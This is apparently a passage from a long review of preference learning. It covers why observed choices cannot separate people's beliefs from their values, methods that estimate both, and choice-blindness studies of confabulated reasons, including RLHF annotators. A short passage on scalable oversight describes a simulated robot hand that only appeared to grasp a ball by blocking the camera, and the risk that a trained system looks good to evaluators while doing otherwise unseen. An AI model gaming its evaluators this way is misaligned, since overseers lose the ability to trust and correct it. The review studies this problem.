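They also give a bound on how badly a learner could do as a result, using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Regret is how much less reward the learner's policy earns than the best policy would have. Whatever the learner does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Suppose it must open one of two doors for someone, and one door is worth 1 to them and the other −1. If it picks the wrong door, its regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, it earns 0 on average, so its regret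 is 1. Without knowing which door the person wants, it can't guarantee a lower regret.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists usually choose a simple one. A learner could likewise prefer the simplest compatible pair, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule favours absurd pairs. They construct three, which the table applies to a driver who takes the coast road every morning.

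| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and drives along the coast anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to make each turn exactly as she makes it, and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates every turn she makes, and always picks the one she hates most |

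All three have descriptions close to the minimum length. Any compatible pair contains enough information to regenerate the policy, so its description cannot be much shorter than the policy's. Each of these three consists of only the policy and a few lines of code.

A realistic pair needs much more. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A faithful planner would have to contain the size of that effect for each kind of product, and do the same for hundreds of other biases. People in different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so a realistic pair must include choices that the policy doesn't settle. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part but present it as a conjecture, without a proof.

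A fourth pair, which doesn't depend on the conjecture, reverses the sign of every reward in the realistic pair and has the planner reverse the signs back before it acts. The behaviour is identical, and the description is hardly any longer because reversing a sign takes very little code. So a learner that relies on simplicity has almost no grounds for concluding that someone wants fewer murders, rather than that they want more and consistently fail to bring them about.

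One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. But they would need to know the true pair first. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the pair in which the driver wants nothing. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three absurd pairs, but not mixtures of them.

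### Normative assumptions

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that people can't have learned all of these from observation. The softmax rule is one such assumption, because it states that people usually choose what brings them more reward. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without some further premise.

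A learner could use a person's own judgment of when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply doing so, because people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order, and people are partly blind to their own biases.

Assuming that people are roughly sensible rules out the absurd pairs, but some ambiguity remains. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house and Bob, who can beat her only with four tens, is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and be judging by the cards, which make it unlikely that Bob has the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he does have them. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but calling is rational either way because her beliefs differ too.

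In practice, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, an observer could find out by watching Alice when she knew what Bob held. The equivalent for the death penalty is to watch what people do after they learn the truth about deterrence. But this requires an assumption about how people respond to evidence. Someone who still supports the death penalty after the correction may care about desert, or may care only about saving lives and be too stubborn to change a position they have defended for years. A learner could fit either explanation to their behaviour.

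### What economists can recover

Econometricians avoid absurd planners by assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, apart from influences that the researcher can't see. They then ask what else they have to assume for the rest to be identifiable, meaning that enough of the available kind of data would determine it. They care about this because they use estimated rewards to predict how people will respond to untried policies. For example, Rawat and Rust describe researchers who estimated Danish car buyers' preferences to predict the effect of cutting the country's very high tax on new cars.

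Choices give an observer fewer numbers than there are unknowns. Suppose a person faces two situations, with two available actions in each. The observer learns only how often the person takes the first action in each situation, which is two numbers. The nine unknowns are four rewards, four beliefs about where the actions lead, and the discount factor, which is the weight the person gives to the future.

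If the rewards are known, the observer can infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Anderson and colleagues of how professional tennis players decide where to aim each serve. The researchers reasonably assumed that a server wants to win the game, so they set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With some further restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, they estimated how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning.

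The usual approach is to assume that people's beliefs are correct (rational expectations) and infer their rewards. The analyst estimates from the data where each action actually leads, and usually assumes a discount factor. The rewards are still ambiguous, so the analyst must also assume either a particular formula for them or, in each situation, the reward of one action. For example, a study of people reading serialized fiction set the reward for giving up on a story at zero and measured the appeal of the next episode against that.

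A model that assumes the wrong reward can match the observed choices perfectly and still make wrong predictions. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the analyst sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often people choose it. Suppose a commuter takes the coast road 90% of the time because it leads past a bakery she likes. Her estimated rewards are log 0.9 for the coast road and log 0.1 for the other road, and the softmax rule turns these back into exactly 90% and 10%. But the estimate includes the bakery's appeal in the reward for the coast road, so if the bakery moves to the other road, the model will still predict that she takes the coast road 90% of the time.

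A model that puts all of a person's support for the death penalty into r makes the same mistake. It treats something the person wants for its consequences as something they want for itself, so it goes wrong as soon as the consequences change. Some predictions are still safe. If trials became expensive enough to take 1 point off everybody's score, all four people in the table would go from 8 to 7, and a learner would predict this correctly even if it had the wrong one of the four. Rawat and Rust note that important classes of predictions hold up in this way even when the analyst can't recover the rewards.

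Observing people in more than one environment also helps. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can identify an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching the agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Comparing a person's score at two levels of belief is a special case of this. But the proof assumes that the observer knows what the agent believes in each environment, or can treat those beliefs as correct, and neither holds for someone who is wrong about deterrence.

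### A stated reason as the missing measurement

In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) concluded that economists should ask people what they expect instead of guessing. He recommended collecting the answers as subjective probabilities, such as how likely someone thinks they are to lose their job. Robert Nau, a decision theorist whom Baccelli quotes, went further and argued that true probabilities can only come from "unsubstantiated verbal reports".

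A stated factual reason looks like this kind of report, and the learner gets it along with the judgment, without having to ask for it separately. When someone says they support the death penalty because it deters murder, a learner seems to get d, which choices could not supply. It seems to get L as well, since "because" suggests that the person's support depends on deterrence.

The statement measures d only if it depends on what the person believes and not on what they value. The reported belief must equal d plus an error independent of L and r. Otherwise the learner will mistake beliefs for values, or values for beliefs, even with a very large sample.

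Suppose a survey covers 10,000 people, and none of them cares about deterrence, so L is 0 for everyone. Half think that murderers deserve to die, with r = 8, and half have no view, with r = 0. Those in favour cite deterrence because it sounds respectable, and report d = 0.8, while those with no view report d = 0. An analyst who takes these reports at face value will see the score rise from 0 to 8 as reported belief rises from 0 to 0.8. The best-fitting formula has L = 10 and r = 0, which describes the person who cares only about lives. The analyst will predict that correcting d to 0.1 would lower support among those in favour to 1, but it will stay at 8. Surveying a million people would produce the same wrong estimates with more statistical confidence.

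This calculation is the same whether the people in favour are insincere or hold a motivated belief. If the belief is motivated, their report measures d accurately, but the analyst still can't separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the value, because the two vary together. The analyst needs differences in belief that come from another source, such as an experimenter who gives new evidence to people chosen at random.

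Manski's kind of question has an advantage over a volunteered reason because an interviewer can ask everybody for a probability, including people who would never have mentioned deterrence, and can ask before raising the death penalty, when nobody has a position to defend. This reduces the pressure to report a belief that fits a position, but it can't undo the effect of values on the belief itself. That effect probably shaped the answers in Ellsworth and Ross's Californian survey. If beliefs depend only partly on values, a stated reason still carries some information about belief, and a learner given the strength of that dependence could adjust for it.

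## Methods that estimate beliefs and rewards together

Choices alone can't separate what people believe from what they value, but a learner with an extra assumption or extra data can try to estimate both. Several research groups have built such methods, which get the missing information from different sources. All of them have to deal with people like Person B, who supports the death penalty only because he thinks murderers deserve to die. If his belief in deterrence is a motivated belief that grew out of this view, a learner that assumes his beliefs and values arose separately may misread him.

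### Explaining a walk to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a program that analyzes a simulated person's walk through a few streets to lunch. She can go to a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two donut shops. The program describes her by how much she likes each place, which places she believes are open, how noisy her choices are and how she handles temptation. It models temptation by dividing a reward's value by 1 + k·t, where t is the delay and k measures impatience. Someone who discounts like this may set out for the café but give in as she passes a donut shop. If she expects this, she may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

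The program uses Bayesian inference. It calculates how probable the observed walk would be under each possible combination of likes, beliefs and habits, and raises the probability of the combinations that predicted the walk well. Before any walk is observed, it assigns equal probability to every value of each quantity within a fixed range, independently of the other quantities.

One walk often has several possible explanations. Suppose a walker takes the long way round and ends at the café, and the noodle shop is closed. She may have been avoiding the donut shop, or she may have wanted noodles, not known about the closure, and settled for the café. The program keeps both possibilities and shows how they depend on each other. The walk suggests that she likes noodles if she was confident that the noodle shop was open, but otherwise it gives no evidence about whether she likes them.

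Evans and colleagues compared the program with human onlookers, asking 40 people to explain this walk and 31 others to explain one that ended at a donut shop. For both walks, the people and the program had the same three most likely explanations, and both rated false beliefs and simple preferences as likelier explanations than temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw one person take three walks, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the onlookers agreed. A version of the program that could not consider temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts.

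The 54% has a margin of error of seven points, so the onlookers may have been evenly split. The comparison also shows only that the program's inferences roughly match those of onlookers. Onlookers can be wrong about a stranger, and a simulated walker has no real preferences to check their inferences against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities for further work.

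### Measuring the belief where the goal is known

The tennis study in the previous section could infer players' beliefs because a server obviously wants to win. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses the same approach to learn the goals of people who misunderstand how a machine's controls work. The method first estimates a person's mistaken belief about the controls by finding the one that best explains their actions in tasks with known goals. It then infers what they want in a new task, assuming they still hold that belief.

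Reddy and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who had badly wrong beliefs about how their moves worked in a grid. Inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn the users' rewards when it assumed their beliefs were correct, but succeeded when it used the beliefs the new method had estimated. A rival method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach. Reddy and colleagues add that their method usually can't find the right beliefs in practice unless the rewards in the first set of tasks are known.

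They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the learner inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then added an assistant that calculated where a player's key press would have taken the craft in the slower game and fired whichever thruster would take it there in the real one. Players landed more often and crashed less, and their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. But the assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier whatever the players believed. The improvement is therefore only indirect evidence that the learner had inferred their beliefs correctly.

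The method needs several tasks with different goals. With only one task, the learner can explain anything a player does by supposing that the player expects any key to fly the craft to the target site. Seeing the same player aim for different sites rules out that explanation, because the learner must account for all the flights with a single set of beliefs.

### Judging a clip by where it leads

The contractors in Christiano's study compared clips a second or two long. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, asked what a learner should infer when an annotator's choice depends partly on what she thinks would happen after the clip ends.

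In their example, a robot has to reach treasure quickly, so each step has a reward of −1. The robot takes one step left in clip A and two steps in clip B. The standard model scores a clip by its partial return, the total reward collected during the clip. Clip A scores −1 and clip B scores −2, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer A. But an annotator who thinks there is a dead end on the left would sensibly prefer B, while one who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would prefer A.

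For a worked example, imagine a row of eight cells with the robot in cell 2 and treasure worth 10 in cell 8. The robot goes left to cell 1 in clip A and right to cell 4 in clip B. Marklund and Van Roy add to the partial return a value V for the clip's last position, which stands for the reward the annotator expects from there on. They call the total the bootstrapped return:

score = reward of each step in the clip + V(last position)

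| | Partial return | V if she thinks the row wraps | Bootstrapped return | V if she thinks it doesn't | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A, ending in cell 1 | −1 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Clip B, ending in cell 4 | −2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The annotator who believes in wrapping thinks that cell 1 is one step from the treasure, so she values it at 10 − 1 = 9. She chooses A, and the other annotator chooses B, although both want the same thing.

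Bradley Knox and colleagues had earlier proposed another score, the cumulative advantage, which adds up how far each move falls short of the best move available. For the annotator who believes the map wraps around, clip A scores 0 because stepping left is the best move, and clip B scores −4. This score explains her choice too, but the learner has to use its own correct map to convert advantages back into rewards. On that map the treasure is six steps to the right, so only a reward at the left edge would explain a preference for moving left. The learner therefore infers a large reward there, which is the same mistake as inferring that the driver on the coast road likes the coast. A robot trained on this reward would keep pushing against the left wall.

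A learner that uses the bootstrapped return fits a reward function and a value function, V. It attributes the high value of cell 1 to V, so the reward function still reflects that the annotator wants the treasure. The learner can then discard V, combine the reward function with its own map, and send the robot right.

The choices can separate the two functions because rewards count throughout the clip, whereas V counts only at the end. If two clips end in the same cell, V is the same for both and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Once the learner knows the rewards, it can infer V from choices between clips that end in different cells.

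Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works if two axioms hold. The first is that the person ranks complete futures, which go on forever, and gambles between them by their expected reward under some reward function. The second is that she has one fixed picture of how things will continue from any point, including what the robot will do and how the world will respond. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she pictures after the first to the one she pictures after the second. Her picture may be wrong, but the starting point must make no difference in it in the long run.

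Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem establishes that, under these axioms, some pair of a reward function and a V reproduces all her choices between clips, and that in any such pair the reward function ranks complete futures as she does. The learner therefore doesn't have to work out which of the fitting pairs is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs also fit the data, but their learner saw only actions. Marklund and Van Roy point out that clips also show outcomes, so a choice between clips is evidence of whether the person got what they wanted.

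They tested the method on two simulated annotators, who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place.

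The simulated annotators chose by the same rule the learner assumed, so the test doesn't show how real annotators choose. The method still works if annotators ignore the future and judge by partial return, because V is then zero everywhere. It fails if they have false beliefs and judge by cumulative advantage. For example, suppose a clip shows the robot pushing against the left wall and staying where it is. An annotator who judges by where the robot ended up will mark it down. One who judges by the quality of the decision may approve, because it was the right move given her beliefs about the grid, and the learner will then infer that she likes robots to push against walls.

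### When the learner knows what the evaluator believes

Evaluators can also be wrong about what happened during the clip itself. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball using people's judgments of videos. The hand sometimes stopped between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball, and people approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating such approval as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. A learner that knows the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball can then conclude that grasping is good.

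In earlier work, Lang and other colleagues represented an evaluator's belief as a probability for each complete sequence of events that could have produced what the evaluator saw. As Marklund and Van Roy explain, this work addressed the danger that a system trained on the evaluator's judgments may learn to look good to the evaluator and do something else out of sight. Lang and Forré consider probabilities over whole sequences unrealistic and assume instead that people think in terms of features. An evaluator's score for a piece of behaviour is then the sum, over all features, of how strongly they believe the feature is present multiplied by how much they like it.

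They illustrate this with a child, Alice, who scores four stories. The learner already knows how strongly she thinks each feature is present.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together imply that she gives non-linear storytelling a weight of 2 and moral lessons a weight of −1. The other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough because only these four weights are unknown. Lang and Forré explicitly assume that the learner already knows the features, how strongly each is actually present in any behaviour, and how strongly the evaluator believes it is present.

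Even then, the scores may fit more than one set of weights. Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as every change to the weights that would leave all of the evaluator's scores the same but alter the value of something the system could do. Suppose a programmer scores four blocks of code, one of which contains a security hole he doesn't notice. His scores would be the same whether he hated security holes or loved them, so the learner could end up rewarding them. If he also scores a fifth block and notices a hole in that one, the ambiguity disappears, although he is still wrong about the earlier block.

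Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The ambiguity disappears if the real features of everything the system could do can be obtained by adding and subtracting multiples of what the evaluator perceives in the examples. So evaluators must sometimes notice each feature that matters, but they needn't notice it every time. Prior knowledge about the weights can make up for missing examples. If the learner knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, it doesn't need Alice's score for story 3.

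Nobody can write down exactly what an evaluator believes, but Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model of those beliefs is sufficient if it can express every combination of values and scores that the true model can, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest taking the features from inside a capable language model. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, they would prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they report no experiments.

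### When the belief comes from the value

Evans and colleagues' program starts by assuming that beliefs and likes are independent. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a similarly structured model in which a person's beliefs depend on the state of the world and their goal affects only their actions.

Under this assumption, the learner treats Person B's belief in deterrence as evidence against the value that produced it. Suppose the learner has inferred from his votes that his support score S is 2, and is told that he believes in deterrence with d = 2. Since S = d·L + r, this means 2L + r = 2. If the learner started by treating all positive values of L and r as equally likely, every mixture between Person A (L = 1, r = 0) and Person B (L = 0, r = 2) remains equally likely. The average is L = 0.5 and r = 1, which is Person C. The learner would put the chance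 that Person B still supports the death penalty without deterrence at 72%, when it is really 88%. If he had voted the same way without believing in deterrence, the learner would have correctly concluded that r is 2, twice its estimate here.

A learner that expected motivated beliefs would reason in the other direction. Suppose that people like A and people like B are equally common, and that 90% of those like B come to believe in deterrence but only 30% of those like A do. Both groups vote the same way, so votes can't distinguish them. But a stated belief in deterrence raises the probability that the speaker is like B from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. Evans and colleagues' approach could include such percentages in its starting assumptions, but someone would have to measure them first.

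Reddy and colleagues assume that a person holds the same beliefs in every task, so a belief can't change with what the person wants. They needed several tasks to rule out the explanation that the player expects whatever they want to happen, which is an extreme form of wishful thinking. For the death penalty, a learner might measure d in a contest that pays for accurate forecasts of murder rates. If Person C believes in deterrence when arguing about punishment but not when forecasting for money, the learner will measure d = 0. It will then attribute all of C's support to desert, and predict an 88% chance, instead of 73%, that C would still support the death penalty if it didn't deter murder.

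Marklund and Van Roy don't discuss motivated beliefs, but their axioms don't require beliefs to be independent of values. The second axiom requires only that a person's expectations about the future stay fixed, however she formed them. An annotator whose desire for the treasure leads her to believe that the grid wraps makes the same choices as one who believes it because she misread the map. The axiom would fail if an annotator's expectations shifted to favour whichever clip she already liked.

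To apply the method to the death penalty, a learner could show people two ten-year histories of a country, one in which the state executes murderers and then stops, and one in which it never executes anyone. The murder rate is the same throughout both, and both end with the same law, so expectations about what comes next don't affect the choice. With σ = 1, Person A chooses the history with executions 50% of the time, Person C 73% and Person B 88%. These are the chances that each of them would support the death penalty if d were 0, and the learner gets them without asking anyone to explain their choices.

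This works because the histories show the murder rate. A pair of chatbot answers about capital punishment doesn't, so the method can't separate the belief that executions deter murder from the belief that murderers deserve to die. People must also accept the histories as described, which Royzman's subjects didn't do with their story. Someone convinced that executions deter murder may assume that the history with executions had fewer murders than described.

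Lang and Forré's method would also handle Person B if the learner knew his beliefs, since the equations don't depend on why he holds them. His score for the death penalty gives 2L + r = 2. Suppose he also gives a score of 2 to secret executions, which he thinks can't deter anyone because nobody hears of them. If he has no other objection to secrecy, that score would give r = 2, and so L = 0.

The learner can infer the wrong values when it has to guess the beliefs. A language model imitating a typical evaluator would probably assume that secret executions don't deter. But suppose Person C, who likes the death penalty and accepts any claim that supports it, thinks they deter just as well because word gets around. C would then also score them at 2, and the learner would conclude that C cares only about desert. It would treat part of C's support as a settled value, although that part depends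 on a false belief and would disappear if C learned the truth.

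## Choice blindness and confabulated reasons

A learner that can't work out someone's beliefs from their choices could ask for their reasons, but the answer only helps if people know why they chose as they did. Some psychologists have tested this by influencing a choice and checking whether people mention the influence. Others have secretly swapped the chosen option for another and checked whether people defend the replacement as their own choice.

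### The stocking study

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study that asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson are unsure why position had this effect, but they suggest that shoppers may hold off on choosing the first items they see.

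Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by naming whatever seems a plausible cause, based on everyday theories about why people choose things, rather than by recalling what caused it. On their account, the shoppers cited the quality of the stockings rather than their position because quality seemed a more plausible reason to prefer a pair. They don't conclude that the shoppers lied or that people are always wrong about themselves. People's explanations will be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, but a stranger could guess correctly in the same way.

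Another of their experiments supports this comparison with a stranger. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib, and the cut made no detectable difference to how strongly the passage affected them. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it added to the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Both groups were wrong, and the readers' reports about their own reactions contained nothing that outsiders couldn't have guessed.

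In a third experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act friendly and half saw him act cold and intolerant. Most of the second group found his accent irritating, although it was the same in both films. They said the accent had made them like him less, but their dislike of him had made them find the accent irritating. Helen made the same kind of mistake when she disliked the road plan because of the mayor and then decided that traffic was the reason.

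Some of the explanations were harder to fault. Students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Word pairs of this kind raised the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the pairs, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". That may be true, and it may also have mattered, because a student who had never seen Tide at home might not have thought of it even after memorising the words. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their hidden influences may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so subjects who named something else may have named a more important cause.

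They also admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position because it sounded silly. Their studies did not include people who were coached in introspection or interrupted in the middle of a decision.

A shopper in the stocking study may also have been partly right about her reason. She may have chosen the last pair because it felt softer to her, and it may have felt softer because she reached it last. The pair was no softer than the others, but its apparent softness would explain her choice, since she wouldn't have picked it if it had felt rough. A learner could still conclude that she likes soft stockings.

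*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptics have mistaken what introspection is for. On this view, people can introspect the process of deciding but could never observe its psychological causes, so getting the causes wrong doesn't discredit introspection. That may be a good defence of introspection, but it's little use to a preference learner, who needs to know the causes to predict which pair the shopper would take if someone rearranged the table.

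### Swapping the photograph

Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced the 52 shoppers as a group, but not which individuals it had influenced. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no research programme continued it. They proposed to do so with a method that exposes individual mistakes.

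*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the method. An experimenter shows a participant photographs of two women and asks which face is more attractive. The experimenter then presents the chosen photograph again and asks why the participant picked it. On some rounds, the experimenter secretly presents the other photograph instead and watches to see whether the participant objects or starts explaining.

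Choice blindness is the failure to notice that the outcome presented as your own choice isn't the one you chose. When the face a participant had chosen was swapped for one they had turned down, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). The rest of the time, they usually gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. If a participant says she chose a woman for her earrings, but the woman she actually chose wore none, her explanation must be wrong. A researcher can know this without comparing her with anyone else.

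People may not care much which of two strangers' faces they choose, though, and they can forget a choice they didn't care about. The same research group later tried the trick with moral and political opinions.

### Reversed opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people walking through a park. Each rated 12 statements on a clipboard, from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, such as whether it can be permissible to do something that might harm the innocent. The others rated issues from the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

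Some statements on the first page were on a paper slip that hid the opposite statements underneath. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue. When they turned back to the first page, someone who had agreed that surveillance "ought to be forbidden" now found the same rating beside a statement that it "ought to be permitted". The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three answers, including two that had changed in this way. To make sure participants understood, the experimenter summed up each answer in a question, asking, for example, "so you do agree that" surveillance should be permitted.

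Participants noticed about a third of the reversals of general principles on the spot, and about half of the reversals of news issues. Those who noticed thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. In all, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. People with strong opinions missed reversals too, with nearly a third going unnoticed even where the original rating was a 1 or a 9.

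Three raters who didn't know the original answers then read transcripts of the explanations and judged which side each one supported. At least once, 53% of the participants argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that all three raters agreed. Participants also argued more strongly when the rating beside the reversed statement was more extreme.

These results support Haidt's social intuitionist model in one respect, since people found arguments for whatever position was on the page. But they also challenge it. Hall and colleagues point out that if a gut feeling had produced the original rating, the reversed statement should have felt wrong, and very often it didn't seem to.

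Participants may have believed everything they said. Surveillance can catch criminals but also invades people's privacy, so someone who opposes it on balance can still sincerely list points in its favour. But participants were wrong to think that these points explained their ratings.

The group next tried the method on voters in the last weeks before Sweden's 2010 general election. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked people how they meant to vote and what they thought about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as the tax on petrol. While each of 113 participants filled in the form, the experimenter secretly completed another one that favoured the opposing coalition, then stuck it over the original. This changed an average of 6.8 answers per participant. Participants had to explain about four of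 these, and they corrected 22% of them. When they added up their answers with the experimenter, 92% accepted a total that placed them in the opposing coalition.

After that, participants' voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale towards the false total, compared with 1.7 points among 47 people whose forms were unaltered. Hall and colleagues report that 48% of participants were willing to consider changing coalition, but this includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after, so the trick hadn't unsettled them. About 35% moved between supporting a coalition and being undecided, or from one coalition to the other.

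Many of those who didn't change their voting intention said that they had always voted for their side or identified with it. They still meant to vote for their coalition after accepting a form on which they disagreed with it about most of the issues. The policies they could argue about fluently don't seem to have decided their vote.

### Traces of the original view

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) got a different result with voters. For *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, they had magicians interview 56 people in Buenos Aires shortly before the 2015 presidential election. Participants noticed 40% of the altered answers they had to justify, but nobody who had named a candidate switched to the other one afterwards. Their most common explanations for not switching were a strong emotional objection to the other party and a complaint that the questions had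 missed what really mattered to them.

The researchers also ran an online version, which 3,106 people completed. Each participant saw four of their own answers again, but for most participants the program had moved two of these to the other side of the scale. Participants rated how confident they were in each answer and then said whether they wanted to change it. They let 55% of the altered answers stand. Among participants whose answers had been altered, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those whose answers had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

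The online test of voting was weaker than the Swedish one. Swedish participants watched the experimenter add up what looked like their own answers, whereas Argentine participants were only told online that a complex algorithm had found them closer to the other candidate. The interviews in Buenos Aires used the Swedish method of adding up answers, so the difference there may come from how divided Argentine politics was at the time. It may also be partly chance, since the interviews included only 56 people.

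The most useful finding for a preference learner is that people were, on average, less confident in the altered answers they accepted than in their genuine ones. Among the online participants who accepted both altered answers, 60% had less confidence in those two than in the two genuine ones. For answers at similar points on the scale, average confidence was 74.2 out of 100 for accepted altered answers and 80.4 for genuine ones. Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception", but some people may also have noticed something odd and not bothered to correct it. Either way, people's original opinions still had some effect after they had accepted the opposite.

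People also noticed changes to their answers more often on the issues closest to their politics. Government supporters most often caught changes to answers about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, and opposition voters most often caught changes to answers about corruption.

Participants' objections aren't always reliable either. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that when people reached an outcome they had wanted through an incorrect action, they rejected it with very high confidence. So a participant who says "that isn't the one I chose" may be rejecting the one they wanted.

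### Annotators who explain the wrong answer

Wu tried the method on the task that supplies data for RLHF. He recruited 50 people online and asked each of them to pick the better answer in 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a standard training dataset. For half of the pairs, a new page then showed one answer on its own, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a written justification. In four of these ten cases, the page showed the answer the person had rejected.

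The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% passed undetected. One annotator had preferred an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, which linked him to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer himself a planet, and the annotator praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Wu also traced where the content of each justification came from, which gives a more mixed picture than the 91%.

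| What the justification drew on | Number of the 200 swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer the annotator had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for detail about Columbus that appeared only in the chosen answer |
| The rejected answer on the page | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps", when only the rejected answer had one |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |
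| The annotator objected | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |

Sixty-nine justifications described the annotator's real choice, more than described the answer on the page. The annotators seem to have written these from memory and barely looked at the page. Only the 42 in the second row are clear confabulations, because the annotator credited their choice to a feature that their chosen answer didn't have. A learner would infer nothing, true or false, about the annotators' values from the 71 vague justifications.

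Eleven of the 50 annotators objected at least once. Another nine never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so 20 (40%) showed some awareness. People may have kept quiet because they assumed the website had made an error, or because they wanted to finish and complaining would take time.

This is one small preprint, and language models first sorted the justifications, though Wu says that all the classifications were then checked manually. The 200 swaps are also weaker evidence than 200 independent trials would be, because they came from only 50 people, 39 of whom missed all four of their swaps. Professional annotators often have both answers in front of them while they write, which should make a swap much easier to spot.

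Wu also treats undetected swaps as a source of wrong labels, meaning wrong records of which answer an annotator preferred. He randomly flipped some of the labels in a training set and found that the reward model's signal halved once between a sixth and a third of them were wrong. But in real annotation nobody swaps the answers, and the system records the annotator's choice before they write a justification, so a confabulated justification doesn't change the label. His swaps are evidence about written reasons, which a learner would use to separate beliefs from values.

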